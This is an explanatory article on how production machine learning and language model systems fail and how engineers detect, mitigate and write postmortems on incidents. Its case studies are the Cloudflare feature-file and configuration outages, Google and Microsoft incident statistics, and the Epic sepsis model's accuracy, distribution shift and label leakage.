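# How deployed machine learning systems fail and how practitioners learn from incidents

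## Machine learning in production, incidents and postmortems

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers say a model is "in production" once people depend on its answers. At many companies, the job of keeping it working falls to a site reliability engineer (SRE), who keeps services running and responds when they fail.

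An incident is an event in which a running system harms its users or operators, or gives them much worse service, and someone must respond. Afterwards the responders usually write a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, and what will change. Postmortems are hard to understand without knowing roughly how the system works, so it helps to follow a single prediction through it.

### One prediction, there and back

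*Introduction*, the opening chapter of O'Reilly's handbook *Reliable Machine Learning*, uses the example of an imaginary online yarn shop whose model recommends further purchases to shoppers, such as one about to check out with blue wool in the cart.

The shop trains its recommendation model well before the visit, using logs of who bought what. Records can go missing or arrive in the wrong format. Losing all of them is easy to notice because training stops. But if only the orders from one country are missing, training still finishes, and the next model is worse for that country.

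Software then turns the logs into features, the input variables the model uses to make a prediction. Here they include the contents of the cart, past purchases, the usual shipping country and the usual price range. Often one piece of code computes a feature for training and another computes it for the live site, and the two can produce different values. If the training code includes tax in prices and the live code doesn't, every live prediction uses slightly wrong inputs. Engineers call this mismatch training-serving skew, and O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* includes it among its postmortem scenarios. According to the guide, most of what goes wrong in large machine learning systems is basic rather than subtle.

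Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past outcomes, then saves the result as a file. It can go wrong because of bugs, bad settings, broken hardware, a shortage of machines or poor record-keeping. O'Reilly relays stories of companies that relied on models nobody knew how to rebuild after the interns who made them had left. Even without understanding the file's contents, engineers can check whether it has the expected size and whether it loads.

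The next stage is serving. When the shopper opens the cart, the site computes the features, sends them to a program that holds the model file, and shows the ranked list that comes back. A bad file can crash that program. The shopper then buys some needles or ignores the list, and the site logs what it showed and what the shopper did. Those logs become training data, so one model's mistakes end up in the data used to train the next.

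A model can also fail because the world has changed since it was trained, even when the software has no fault. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained in 2019 would give face masks very different weight from one trained in 2020.

This loop can run many times a day. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed 3,000 pipelines at Google over four months. Pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, though most trained about one model a day and a few trained close to a thousand. Only one in four retrainings led to deployment. Training used less than a third of the computing. About half of the pipelines had steps that block a model when its data contains errors or its scores are poor.

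Some of these faults are obvious because the program crashes or requests return errors. Others cause a silent failure, in which the system keeps answering without error messages but its answers are wrong or worse than before. In Google Prodcast's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, Todd Underwood, who led reliability at the AI company Anthropic in 2025, gave the extreme example of a fraud detector that marks every payment as fraud. Each request gets a prompt, well-formed reply, but the shop can no longer take money. The host said it "might as well be down". Milder failures are harder to classify. If the yarn shop's suggestions are poor for people who buy needles but no yarn, engineers need to know how the system performed in the past to tell whether this is a known weakness to improve some day or an urgent incident that began this morning.

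### The same walk through a language model

A language model product has more parts between the file and the user. The file holds the weights, the numbers that training has set. Given some text, the model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

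*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator or developer picks. Say two tokens are in play and the better one scores two points higher. At *T* = 1 it comes up 88% of the time, at *T* = 2 only 73%. A wrong value here changes the character of every answer while the weights stay exactly as they were, and nothing reports an error.

The provider places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. With tools such as web search or a command line, the model can work as an agent, carrying out a task by taking actions. All of this runs behind ordinary web infrastructure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a Microsoft platform in which a gateway receives requests,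 a load balancer spreads them over machines, and an inference engine loads the weights and applies the sampling settings.

Faults can enter a deployed language model system at several points. Somebody may deploy invalid weights. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's records, reports that even correct weights can produce gibberish on a worn-out graphics processor. A line added to the system prompt to fix one behavior can disrupt others. If the harness drops the early part of a conversation, a working model will seem to lose track of what was said earlier. The same study describes characters that users can't see on screen but that still reach the model. An attacker could use them to change the model's response, so engineers added code to strip them out. Errors can do more harm when the model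 uses tools, because a wrong token in a command can delete a file. Where a provider trains on users' ratings or conversations, the model's outputs also influence its later training data.

Most recorded incidents produce obvious errors. Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 and attributed about 60% to the inference engine and 20% to infrastructure. Roughly 74% involved HTTP 500, the generic server error code. In the older Microsoft sample, 14.5% of severe incidents were "invalid inference", where the service returned a result normally but the result was bad. That share probably understates how often silent failures happen, because an incident database includes only failures that somebody noticed.

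### From alert to postmortem

Chen and colleagues divide the response to an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. The postmortem comes after.

Detection usually starts with an alert. Monitoring software compares a measurement with a threshold and, if the measurement crosses it, pages the person on call, who must respond at once. One Microsoft alert fires when more than 4% of calls fail over an hour. A lower threshold would catch more faults but cause more false alarms. In Google's *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise alerting on symptoms that customers feel and generally not on internal causes, because unusual internal readings often occur without harming anyone.

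Automated monitoring has worked less well for generative AI. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Part of the gap exists because the generative AI services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview. Monitors caught about 74% of incidents in the 2025 sample, which may reflect progress or a narrower set of severe incidents on one platform.

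In triage, someone decides how bad the problem is and which team should take it. Diagnosis is then a loop of guessing and testing. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its SRE handbook, recommends asking what touched the system last, since working systems tend to keep working until something changes. Underwood's similar rule of thumb is to suspect the model if it is brand new and terrible, but to suspect the underlying systems if it ran untouched for weeks and then went bad together with five others. Sometimes the change happens outside the company. According to O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, machine learning incidents differ from others most in their strong tie to real-world events and user behaviour.

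Mitigation is any action that stops the harm, whether or not anyone understands the cause. It can come before diagnosis, although the usual list puts it last. Google tells engineers to get the service working before they look for the cause of a major outage. Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of an incident* distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the impact, from a fix, which ends it permanently. This fits practice at Microsoft, where bugs in code caused 21.5% of severe generative AI incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of these incidents by changing code. They improvised in 22.4% of cases and returned to an earlier version in 15.2%, while 19.7% cleared up without intervention.

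A rollback returns a system to its previous version. It works best alongside a canary release, in which engineers send a small share of traffic to a new version and watch it before releasing it more widely. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of traffic, it fails 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests, instead of the 20% it would fail if released to everyone. The engineers see that the small group's error rate is higher than everyone else's and roll back.

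The postmortem then looks for contributing factors, the several conditions that together produced the incident. Google notes that in complex systems, an incident may result from a combination of factors rather than any single cause.

### Why the ordinary checks fit badly

The canary arithmetic depends on being able to count failures. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), Murphy and Underwood argued that machine learning undermines failure counting and most other practices that SREs rely on. (MLOps is the work of building, deploying, monitoring and retiring models.) They start by noting that a model's answers vary, whereas ordinary software is at least ostensibly deterministic, and that data drives a model's behaviour as much as code or configuration does.

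An engineer can check an ordinary database by sending the query SELECT 1 and expecting a 1. The nearest equivalent for a model is a fixed list of questions with expected answers. Murphy and Underwood imagine asking how many legs humans have and expecting "two". A better model might reply that most people have two but some have one or none, and it would fail the test. It is also hard to set a limit on response time, because summarizing several hundred pages should take longer than answering yes or no.

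Canary releases also work less well for machine learning models. Model behaviour depends on what users do, which changes over time, so good evidence may take longer to collect than the release schedule allows. Several models often run at once and influence one another, which leaves no stable comparison group. At a 2025 conference of reliability engineers, Microsoft's Brendan Burns described how Azure, the company's cloud service, validates new models in its interface. Other language models judge the output, and the team checks whether enough employees have clicked the equivalent of a thumbs-up. According to one assessment, these checks rule out outrageous answers but don't give a clear measure of quality. In a 2024 survey, half of the practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in production.

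It can be hard to decide what to undo after an incident. Rebuilding the program that serves a model seldom helps, because it is only a thin layer around the model. Building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months, and even a revised system prompt may need days or weeks of systematic testing. Customers are in a worse position because they cannot see the system's components. "GPT-4o" at 16:18 may not be the same system as "GPT-4o" at 18:16, because the provider may have changed the weights, the prompt or a safety filter in between.

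Microsoft's engineers ended 15.2% of severe generative AI incidents by rolling something back, and a provider that keeps the old weights and the old prompt can restore both. But it is hard to know which of several recent changes to reverse. Records of what users did in response to the bad version also stay in the logs after a rollback until someone removes them.

### Debts and folk wisdom

Part of this diagnosis dates from 2015, when Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt, a metaphor the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the extra work that later results from having moved quickly. The paper argued that machine learning systems have all the technical debt of ordinary code, plus some of their own that is harder to see because it lies between components rather than in any line of code.

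"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes the problem of entanglement, in which "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, a model might score products as 2*x*₁, where *x*₁ is a shopper's past spending. An engineer then adds *x*₂, spending over the past year, which is nearly the same number for most shoppers. Retraining may settle on *x*₁ + *x*₂, which fits just as well. If the feed for *x*₂ later breaks and reads zero, scores fall by about half, even though *x*₁ is still correct and used to be enough on its own.

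Another is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose the yarn shop's marketing team finds the logged recommendation scores and mails a discount to every customer with a score above 0.9. The model's owners later switch to a scale from 0 to 100. All their tests pass, but nearly every customer now gets a discount.

Hidden feedback loops arise when two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what visitors click, which changes how the second behaves, even though no code connects the two.

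The paper offers experience and examples rather than measurements, and states that no strict metric exists for this kind of debt. Its acknowledgments credit colleagues and "accumulated folk wisdom." Much operating knowledge is similarly tacit, meaning that people use it but have not put it into words, or cannot fully do so. For example, an engineer may glance at a graph and suspect the database without being able to list the signs.

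Google compares explaining how to troubleshoot to explaining how to ride a bike, but insists that people can learn and teach troubleshooting. It is unclear how much of what experienced operators know can be put into documents, tests or tools. In Microsoft's records, engineers resolved generative AI incidents faster when a written troubleshooting guide existed. This is encouraging, but the guides may not be the reason, because teams tend to write them for failures they already understand, which would be quicker to resolve anyway.

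## Cloudflare's oversized feature file and the commonest causes of outages

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. A request for a customer's page first reaches a Cloudflare machine, where a program called the core proxy screens it for attacks and then passes it on. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to give every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. Customers write rules that use the score, for instance to block requests that look automated.

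On 18 November 2025 the proxy began returning errors for most of this traffic. *Cloudflare outage November 18, 2025* (2025), by ThousandEyes, an outside firm that monitors the internet, names X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a postmortem the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), and called the outage the company's worst since 2019. The fault was in the file that lists the model's features, not in the model itself.

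### How a permission change stopped the proxy

Cloudflare rebuilds the feature file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. To build the file, a program queries a database for the names of a table's columns, and each column becomes a feature. The database software, ClickHouse, spreads a table over many machines. Users query a combined table in a database named "default", while the data is stored in underlying tables in a second database, "r0". Until that morning, a query for the column names returned only those in "default".

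At 11:05 UTC engineers deployed a change that let users see the r0 tables too. This improved security by letting the database check each user's limits separately instead of running everything through one shared account. But the query that produced the feature file named the table and not the database. On any machine that had the change, the query now returned the r0 columns as well, which put duplicates in the feature file. The query had always depended on the r0 tables not being visible to its account, the kind of hidden dependence that Sculley and colleagues called technical debt.

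For speed, the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, and it accepts at most 200. The model used about 60, so the limit looked generous. (Doubling 60 gives only 120. To pass 200 the count must have more than tripled, but Prince says only that the rows more than doubled.)

The newer version of the proxy, written in the programming language Rust, correctly checked the number of features against the limit and produced an error. The code then called `unwrap()`, which takes the value out of a result but stops the program if the result is an error. Whoever wrote this code had in effect assumed that the file would never exceed the limit. The proxy crashed, and visitors got HTTP 5xx codes, which indicate server errors.

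### Two hours of looking elsewhere

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Responders open an incident call |
| 13:05 | They move two internal services to an older proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
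| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The table follows the postmortem's timetable. The postmortem's text gives the start as 11:20, and a later Cloudflare post gives the outage's length as about two hours and ten minutes, so the published durations are imprecise.

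Detection took three minutes, but finding the bad file took another two hours, mainly because the errors came and went. Engineers were gradually applying the permission change to the ClickHouse machines. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the cluster, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the change. So the whole network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. Once every machine had the change, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

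Gradual rollout normally limits the damage from a bad change, as with the canary releases described earlier. Here the change was rolled out gradually, but the file it affected went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout therefore didn't limit the damage from each bad file, and it made the pattern of failures harder to interpret.

The system had briefly recovered on its own, which is unusual for an internal fault, so the responders suspected an attack. Then Cloudflare's status page went down. Another company hosts that page so that it does not depend on Cloudflare, and its failure was a coincidence, but some of the team took it to mean that somebody was attacking both. In the incident chat, engineers worried about Aisuru, the source of recent, very large attacks that flood their targets with traffic. Others tried limiting accounts and redirecting traffic to restore Workers KV, a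 storage service that many Cloudflare products use, because the trouble had appeared there first. Google's advice to ask what touched the system last would have led them to the cause, a change to database permissions, but that change was several steps removed from the symptom.

Responders eventually mitigated the outage by putting an old copy of the file in the distribution queue and restarting the proxy. During the outage, security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed to fix it. Customers often couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was also down. After the fix, a backlog of logins overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30.

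### A crash and a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving customers from its old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Both proxies received the same bad file. FL2 crashed, while FL kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

Customers on FL who didn't use bot scores noticed nothing. Those who used the scores to block bots turned away real people, because a score of zero marked every visitor as a bot. The wrong scores didn't produce 5xx errors, so they don't appear in Prince's graph of the outage, which counts those errors.

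The old proxy, FL, probably behaved better for most customers. But if the whole network had still been on FL that day, there would have been no wave of server errors to alert engineers, and Cloudflare might have learned of the problem from customers whose sales had dropped. In its later analysis, Cloudflare said the program that reads the file should have rejected it and carried on with validated defaults, which neither proxy did, even though this would have lost some recent tuning. If the bot module failed anyway, the proxy should have let traffic through with a passing score.

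### Seventeen days later

On 5 December Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the network's HTTP traffic. According to the postmortem, which Cloudflare (2025) again published the same day, engineers were responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To catch attacks that exploited it, they were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off.

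Engineers disabled the rule through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for the "killswitch", which turns off misbehaving rules, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule. A bug that had been in the code for years then made it try to record results from the set of rules it hadn't run. Those results didn't exist, so the code failed.

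This time the old proxy broke and the new one kept working. Cloudflare credits Rust's strict type system, which does prevent this kind of error. But Rust did not prevent the November crash, because it allows programmers to call `unwrap()`, which panics on an error instead of handling it.

Cloudflare was still working on its fixes when the second outage happened. In November, Prince had listed four: treating the company's own configuration files with the same suspicion as files from users, adding more global kill switches, stopping error reports from overwhelming the machines, and reviewing how every proxy module fails. An existing killswitch set off the December outage. By 5 December, the global configuration system was under review, and the company had explained its plans to hundreds of customers. It believed those plans would have helped contain the second outage, but it had not finished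 deploying them.

The response was much faster. An alert fired after three minutes, and Cloudflare reversed the change 21 minutes later. It's hard to credit this speed to November's lessons, because the errors were steady and began within a minute of a deliberate change, which made the cause very easy to diagnose.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, points out that dealing with known reliability risks takes time. The seventeen days between the November and December outages were a short time to rebuild how a worldwide network receives its settings. After the December outage, Cloudflare locked down all changes to the network until it had better rollback. It could have taken this cruder measure in November, but that would have slowed protection for customers, and the December change was part of an urgent defence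 against a real threat.

### Code Orange

Two weeks later the company published a plan, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), which put this work ahead of everything else. According to the plan, both outages involved configuration changes that skipped the stages used for new software. Cloudflare releases software first to employees, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and automatically reverses the release if readings are bad at any stage. But a new configuration setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. The company aimed to release configuration through the same stages, make every system fail in a defined way, and ensure that engineers could reach their tools in an emergency, all by the end of March 2026.

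On 20 February 2026, a change made under the plan caused an outage of its own. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which staff removed by hand on request. Engineers wanted to replace this manual step with a safer automatic one. The new task queried an internal service for the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter `pending_delete` without a value. The service treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, and the task began deleting them.

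The task removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it, and full recovery took just over six hours. The damage was limited to about a quarter of the blocks because the task worked through the list step by step. Recovery was slow because the planned system for restoring a known good state wasn't in production yet. Tests had covered what a customer would do, but not a background task running on its own. In this bug, as in the similar one from November, a query lacked a condition and the program that used the result didn't check it.

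In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced in a second post, *Code Orange*, that it had finished the programme. A tool named Snapstone now releases configuration in stages, monitors the effects and reverses bad changes. If a machine can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one. More than 200 staff took part in an emergency drill in April. The company also wrote its lessons into a rulebook, the Codex, and AI code reviewers flag violations. One rule forbids `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts.

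Cloudflare says that under these rules, reviewers would have rejected the code behind both 2025 outages. That is easy to believe for `unwrap()`, since a simple text search can find it. A broader rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state, but reviewers must work out what "expected" means. That was the hard part in November, because nobody had written down that the column query relied on the old permissions.

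### Google's 96 broken pipelines

Outages in machine learning systems commonly have little to do with the model. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines nearly 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. It classifies each outage by whether machine learning was at its centre and whether it arose because the system was distributed, meaning that many machines had to coordinate. Most of the outages were not centred on machine learning.

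The counts come from secondhand accounts of the talk. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), lecture notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures, or 62.5%, had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes were a scheduler that ran jobs wrongly or a step that joined data from several sources incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a Google engineer's slides, lists 30% of the failures as "inherent to ML" and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. Both accounts attribute a minority of the failures to machine learning, but their figures differ slightly. The slides' 30% would be about 29 of the 96 failures, while the notes imply 36, perhaps because some outages were hard to classify.

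The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 would presumably count among the 60 that were "not specific to machine learning". But only a system with a learned model has a feature file, so the people who run models still share responsibility for preventing such failures. Relevant advice had been public since 2021. That year, McGlohon listed newly generated feature data as one way a change can enter production, and advised engineers to check data updates as well as new code. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, proposed a list of events that should count against a model's reliability, including data that are "too big" and a model that won't load.

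Underwood adds, from experience rather than a count, that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from systems issues such as stalled pipelines or wrong serving settings. The Google record is also limited because it covers a single, old pipeline. According to the Stanford notes, the share of failures specific to machine learning should rise as the tools around models improve and ordinary faults become rarer.

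### Microsoft's two records

Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's records of severe incidents in language model services between June 2020 and February 2024. They attribute 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to the way customers used the service and 12.7% to operators' mistakes. None of the five categories is for badly trained models. Several of the smaller subcategories resemble parts of the Cloudflare outage: code that fails to validate the data a model receives (6.7%), code that mishandles errors (6.3%), and missing settings or fixed limits that cause failures under unexpected conditions (5.0%).

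These incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65 for Microsoft's other cloud services. The company did not disclose the real units. The ratio is about 1.7, although the paper also gives it as 1.83 without explanation. Low-severity incidents raise the average because they are not urgent and stay open for a long time, but they don't fully explain the gap, which remains when Chen and colleagues compare incidents of the same severity.

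Detection probably explains some of it, since people rather than monitors found 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% at other services. A monitor's alert usually includes the name of the failing service and a link to instructions. Reports from people often lack both, and 14.3% of them had to move to another team, compared with 9.3% of monitors' alerts. The generative AI services also had less varied monitors, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with about 74 at the other services. But the generative AI services were also new, and engineers ended fewer of their incidents with quick improvised fixes. The study can't separate the effects of these causes.

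Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% were inference engine failures, and around 40% of those were timeouts, in which a request took too long. Timeouts therefore made up nearly a quarter of all the incidents. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a particular model, whereas Cloudflare's November outage affected many services at once.

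Monitors detected about 74% of these incidents, against 61.7% in the earlier record. Some of the rise may be progress, but the two percentages describe different things:

- The earlier detection figure covers incidents of every severity. The later one covers two adjacent levels, 2 and 2.5, on a scale that runs from 0 (worst) to 4.
- The earlier study took in all of Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, including unfinished ones. The later one examined a single platform with live customers.
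- Most of the later incidents involved HTTP 500 errors, which a monitor can simply count. (Their share is also about 74%, but it is a separate measurement and the match is a coincidence.)

False alarms don't explain the difference. The earlier detection figures appear to include them, but removing them at the published rates raises the human share only from 38.3% to about 39.4%. To show that monitoring had improved, Microsoft would have to compare the same services at the same severity levels in both periods, and neither paper makes that comparison.

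### What users report, and what nobody does

Both Microsoft records come from a provider, whereas *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers people who run open models on their own machines. The researchers collected 5,302 issues that users had posted on GitHub about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models before 23 April 2025, and narrowed them to 705 confirmed failures. Crashes made up 61.1% of these, and in another 33.9% the program ran but did the wrong thing, such as repeating itself without end. Faults in the surrounding environment, such as incompatible software versions, caused 45.7% of the failures, and mistakes in the user's own configuration caused 25.4%.

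This population differs from Microsoft's in that it includes amateur operators and has no team on call, but most of its problems also arose outside the model. The share of wrong output is more than twice the 14.5% that Chen and colleagues found among severe incidents, possibly because these users read what their model writes, while a provider mostly monitors error codes and response times. However, the researchers began with a keyword search for words such as "error", "crash" and "fail", so the sample may have missed posts complaining that a model had become dull.

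All of these records depend on decisions about what to count. Ranganathan and colleagues left out low-severity incidents to avoid weak signals, but a small, lasting decline in answer quality is likely to look like a weak signal. They also gave each incident a single category, and when several factors contributed, they chose whichever appeared first in the written summary. Under that rule, the Cloudflare outage could count as a configuration failure or as a crash, depending on which the summary mentioned first. Chen and colleagues picked the most prominent category, which also requires judgment. The engineers who labelled incidents agreed very closely in both studies, but that shows only that they applied the rules consistently. None of the records includes the harm that AI agents do with their tools, which other researchers count separately.

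The largest omission from incident records is the failures that nobody noticed. If monitors caught 74 of 100 recorded incidents and another 50 went unnoticed, their true detection rate would be 74 out of 150, or 49%. The 50 is hypothetical, since nobody knows the real number. Murphy and Underwood argue that the quality of a model's answers, measured end to end, is the only metric that matters for its reliability, and that infrastructure alerts miss much of it. If they are right, the records are most complete for the failures that matter least to this kind of system. Similarly, according to the Stanford notes, failures specific to machine learning are a small share of the total but can be more dangerous because they are harder to detect and fix.

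The notes open with a story of this kind, which an executive told their author. A company paid consultants to build a model that predicted how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model worked well, and the company boasted about it to investors. About a year later the forecasts had drifted, without any program crashing or alarm going off. Some goods expired on the shelves and others sold out. The inventory staff noticed the pattern and corrected the predictions by hand, until the predictions became too poor to use.

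## A hospital sepsis alarm that stopped fitting its patients

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Researchers have studied it much more closely than the grocery case, which is secondhand and has no figures. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives.

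Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospitals keep their patients' charts. It released the first version of the model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model takes data from a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100. This version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

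*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ)))

Here the *x*s are the inputs, which included antibiotics, and the *b*s are the weights. Epic set the weights using records from three health care organisations, and the weights stayed fixed afterwards. Each hospital chose a threshold, and a score at or above it triggered an alert to staff. Epic suggested between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

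### One alarm in eight

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (about 7%).

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The model got 0.63. Epic's own documents and its studies with other health systems gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

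At Michigan's threshold the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 83% of the stays without it (its specificity). This may sound tolerable for a screening tool, but sepsis is rare. In 1,000 stays, about 70 involve sepsis, and the model flags 23 of those. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 930, which is 158. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

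23 / (23 + 158) ≈ 13%,

or about one in eight. The paper's raw counts agree. The model alerted on 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so it caught 843, and 843 / 6,971 is 12%. Even if it had caught all 70 cases in the example, only 70 of 228 alarms would have been right, because most of the false alarms come from the large group without sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold suited a team that wanted to catch more cases, even with more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Michigan's choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

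Epic's definition of sepsis also explains part of the gap. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not consider Epic's analysis wrong.

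The alarm was most useful when staff would otherwise have acted too late. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the alarm missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 684 who did not. The alarm therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients who got antibiotics late or not at all.

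### When the patients changed

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an extreme case of distribution shift and says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis.

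It helps to split distribution shift into two parts. Write *x* for a patient's recorded data and *y* for whether the patient develops sepsis. Then

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

The first factor, which patients are in the hospital, changed when hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the healthier patients stayed away. The second factor, the chance of sepsis given the recorded data, changed when a fever became more likely to mean COVID-19. The model's weights were fixed, so they still reflected the old relationship between the data and sepsis.

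Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured how much the alerts increased. They compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

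The drop in elective patients can explain why the share rose, but not why the number of alerts rose by 43%. If the only change had been fewer patients who never set off the alarm, there would still have been about 953 alerts a day. The extra 410 must have come from new patients or from patients who had become sicker.

These alerts may not have been wrong. The study did not measure accuracy, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Kamran and colleagues also cite later work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. The pandemic may have raised scores generally without changing the ranking much, which would explain both findings, since many more patients would then cross a fixed threshold. Nurses would still have been right to complain, because even accurate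 alerts are disruptive when staff are short, and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

Most shifts are slower. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Finlayson and colleagues list many ordinary causes of shifts, including a new blood test, a new set of diagnosis codes, a merger with a rural practice, and payment rules that lead hospitals to record sepsis more often.

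### Inputs that carry a clinician's suspicion

The model had another fault, unrelated to the pandemic. Doctors often begin treating sepsis before the patient meets its formal definition. They order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. These orders go into the health record, and a model that uses them can predict sepsis well by detecting that a doctor already suspects it, a problem researchers call label leakage. The alert then gives that doctor no new information.

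Kamran and colleagues tested for it on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Alarms that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

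At 0.47, the model did slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria, so the last row covers the situation where a warning would usually have been most useful.

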